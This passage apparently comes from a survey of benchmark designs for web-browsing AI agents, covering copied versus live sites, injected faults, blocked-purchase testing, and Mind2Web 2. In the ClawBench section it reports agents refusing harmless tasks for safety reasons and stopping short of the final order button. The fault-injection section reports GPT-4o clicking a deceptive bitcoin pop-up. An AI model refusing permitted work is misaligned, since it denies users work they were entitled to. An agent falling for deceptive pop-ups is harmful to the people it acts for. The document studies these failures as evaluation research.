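Longer tasks can cause a drop this large even without live websites. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks take a person about two minutes, and 20.6% on the paper's own tasks, which take about 1.6 hours. The testers controlled the main environment in both cases.

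### Copies and real sites

A direct test of whether scores on copies carry over to the original sites would have one agent do the same tasks on both, with the same grading. Such comparisons are rare. The closest is a small experiment in *WebChoreArena*, which tested three models on WebArena's copies and on 70 similar chores on real websites.

| Model | Copies | Real sites | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
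| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | −12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | +2.3 |

The models rank in the same order on the copies and the real sites, but two rankings of three models would agree by chance one time in six. On the real sites, GPT-5 completed 22 chores and Gemini 17, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4o is far behind the other two in both settings, which is a firmer result.

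Both stronger models' success rates fell by about a third on the real sites. But the tasks were different, many sites blocked the agents, and changing pages made the answers hard to check, any of which could explain the drop.

Live sites do not always give lower scores than copies. *Surfer 2* reports 97.1% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites, and 69.6% on WebArena, which uses copies, for the same agent. WebArena's tasks are harder in other ways, and its scoring program rejects some correct work.

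Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether scores on WebForge's generated sites match scores on real ones. They note that another benchmark, with 100 hard tasks from four existing collections, also ranks Gemini-3-Pro above Claude-4.5-Sonnet, with an OpenAI model third. This is weak support because the agreement again covers only three positions, and the OpenAI model was GPT-5 in one test and GPT-5.2 in the other.

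### Adding faults on purpose

Testers can better isolate the effect of site behaviour by adding faults to an existing benchmark. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) used a program between the agent and the website to delay pages or replace them with error messages, while keeping the tasks and grading the same. They tested three GPT-4o agents, one on each of WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, a benchmark with copies of popular sites such as Amazon and Uber.

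| Benchmark | No faults | Network errors | Network errors, agent told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (copies) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL (copies) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager (live) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebVoyager, a short instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error restored almost all of the lost successes. The agent could do the tasks but gave up too early. The same instruction helped less on WebArena and not at all on REAL, so how much a fault lowers the success rate depends heavily on the software around the model.

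These drops aren't estimates of the gap between copies and real sites, because Kara and colleagues caused the errors deliberately and real sites fail less often. GPT-4o is also long out of date. A fault can affect copies and live sites differently. Slow-loading scripts lowered scores on the copies but hardly affected scores on WebVoyager, whose pages use so many scripts that delaying a few made little difference.

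Ordinary pop-ups with a close button caused few problems, but GPT-4o clicked on a deceptive pop-up offering free bitcoin in 109 of 112 REAL tasks.

Logins and bot checks are harder to test this way, and none of these experiments compares results with and without them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a failure on a live site does not separate what the agent could not do from what the site did not allow. It proposes comparing merchants while keeping the task and method fixed, which would at least show which sites hinder the agent.

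### Buying things without paying

Most live-web benchmarks avoid purchases because a successful agent would place real orders. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes purchases, along with bookings and job applications, among its 153 tasks on 144 live websites. A person first does each task and identifies the message to the website's server that would complete it. When the agent sends a matching message, software saves its contents and blocks it. An LLM judge then compares the agent's run and the saved message with the person's.

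The flight from Seattle to Boston would suit this method. The blocked message would show the date, the flight and the passenger's name without anyone buying a ticket. If fares had changed since the person's run, the judge would still have to decide whether a different flight is acceptable.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 came seventh of eight models, with 6.5%. An agent using GPT-5.4 scored far higher on Online-Mind2Web, at 83%, but the tasks and software were different. GPT-5.4 also ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often stopped just before the final "Submit" or "Place order" button, and that some refused harmless tasks for safety reasons. GPT-5.4's score therefore reflects caution and the choice of software as well as ability.

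Grading was also a problem. The published percentages imply that the judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs, the human reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23. That means they didn't pass any of the same runs, even though their overall pass rates were close, at 6.5% and 8.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, each passed just over 50 runs, and they agreed on 47 of them.

The benchmark also covers ordinary work incompletely, because it leaves out tasks that require an identity document or a code sent to a phone, and real payments that can't be stopped safely.

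### What short answers leave out

An agent can score well on BrowseComp, a benchmark of short-answer questions, without filling in a delivery address, choosing among several good hotels or writing a report that a colleague could use. The questions also use odd clues. Someone trying to remember a 1990s television series might recall the plot or the theme tune, but probably not that one actor's father worked in law enforcement.

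Results from Gill and colleagues suggest that the omitted work is difficult. In one of their KNOWS tasks, the agent must research the history of video games and make a slide show for 12-year-olds, with sources and pictures in specified places. The best agent fully completed fewer than 3% of such tasks, although its partial scores ranged from about 35% to 70%. Agents failed more often on steps that involved layout or faithfulness to a source.

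The 3% figure may be somewhat too low. The scoring programs agreed with an expert on 82% of individual steps, and the video-game task has 22 steps. If a program wrongly failed 5% of correct steps, each independently, a perfect slide show would pass all 22 only about a third of the time.

Defenders of short-answer questions can compare them to programming contests. Contest problems are artificial and don't test whether someone can maintain old code or work out what a customer wants. They are still useful because a computer can check the solutions, and anyone who solves the hardest ones can clearly program. Likewise, an agent that finds an obscure poem from a few clues has shown persistence and skill in searching, and the tester can check its answer in seconds.

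The analogy works only if models that are good at the narrow skill also tend to be good at the broader ones. WebForge offers a partial test, because Yuan and colleagues put information-finding and purchasing tasks on similar generated sites and graded them in the same way. Among the ten models that received screenshots, those that scored higher on finding information usually scored higher on purchasing too, with a correlation of 0.92 between the published scores.

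However, that figure comes from models of very different strength, and almost any test would separate the best from the worst. The prediction can fail for models closer in strength. GPT-5-Mini scored 11 points higher than Gemini-3-Flash at finding information but 14 points lower at purchasing.

GPT-5.4 is a more extreme case. It had the best score of the 11 models on LiveBrowseComp but came near the bottom of *ClawBench*. The reply therefore justifies using short-answer questions to measure search, and perhaps to identify models that are weak at everything, but not using a lead of a few points to choose an agent for booking flights.

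### Mind2Web 2's answer to changing facts

*Mind2Web 2* bases its tasks on ordinary searches that people might want done, even though the answers may change from day to day. Each task's list of requirements stays fixed.

One example task is to find five pieces of IKEA furniture within a budget. The judging program checks each piece separately and gives partial credit, but staying within the budget is a critical requirement. If three pieces meet all their conditions and the total is within budget, the score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. If the total is over budget, the score is zero. Some checks also depend on earlier ones, so an agent that identifies the wrong research paper gets no credit for finding its author's email address.

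The program also checks whether the pages the agent cites support its statements. An agent that gives an old, memorized price can't get full credit unless it cites a page that shows that price. This also makes leaked answers less useful.

OpenAI Deep Research, the best of the ten systems in the original tests, achieved 50% to 70% of human performance in about half the time. The systems had particular trouble with tasks that needed real-time information, a weakness that a benchmark limited to facts that don't change would not have shown.

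The main drawback is labour, as each task took nearly eight hours, or 20 to 30 times the estimated writing time for a question in the Korean benchmark. A task may also become easier or harder for an unchanged agent, because another tester can apply the same requirements next year but the shop may sell different furniture at different prices.

### Freezing only part of the task

Mixed designs control the parts that the scoring depends on and leave other parts live. *OSWORLD 2.0* hosts the services whose final state it inspects, but the agent also has a browser and sometimes visits the open web. The published statistics count those visits together with other browser use, so they don't show how much live pages affect the scores.

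Gill and colleagues have agents search the live web and then write in Google's online office programs, where software can inspect the finished document. They considered saving copies of the web pages but decided this would make the search artificially easy. Instead, they mostly chose facts that don't change and appear on several sites, so one missing page shouldn't ruin a task.

To train an agent rather than test it, Awadallah and colleagues use live sites for tasks that need no login and six replicas for tasks such as sending email. They can check a replica's database after the agent acts, but they rely on an LLM judge for live sites. The replicas let the agent practice actions that would be risky on real accounts, but scores from replicas and live sites aren't equally reliable.

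The contest that Han entered with WebFovea combines live sites with short answers. The organizers run each team's agent on 100 hidden tasks, and the agent must operate the site before submitting an answer. They also review the trajectories and code by hand. Each team can test at most once a day for a week and sees only its total score, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the hidden questions.

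A mixed version of the flight task could let the agent look up an airline's baggage rules on the live web and then book on a hosted site with fixed fares. The tester would have to keep the two consistent, because a change in the airline's baggage fee could change which flight on the hosted site is cheapest overall.

### The designs side by side

The table's ratings are judgements based on the evidence from all the designs. The scoring column covers errors in the questions, answer keys and grading.

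| Design | Realism | Repeatability | Scoring error | Upkeep | Exposure to leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, live web | Real pages, unusual requests | Medium: answers last, but pages and search tools change | Low for matching answers; faults in about 5% of one BrowseComp-Plus sample | Low at first; new questions needed as models learn the old ones | High |
| Short answers, fixed corpus | Low: no websites to operate | High with the same retriever and harness | Similar to the live version | Low | Low during the test if the corpus contains no copies of the questions |
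| Everyday tasks, live web | High, though often without logins or purchases | Low | High: depends heavily on the judge | High | Varies; lower for tasks that require actions |
| Live purchases and forms with the last step blocked | Very high up to the last step | Low | Uncertain: agreement on successes varies by agent | High | Low |
| Self-hosted copies | Everyday requests, simplified sites | High with the same version and harness | Medium: Gan and colleagues found 15% to 25% of successes missed in one benchmark | Low after costly construction | Low for actions, higher for answers |
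| *Mind2Web 2* | High for research, no purchases | Medium: requirements stay fixed, web changes | Low for each check, but errors can add up | High | Fairly low |
| Mixed designs | High where the live part matters | Medium | Varies with the share left to a judge | High | Depends on the live part |
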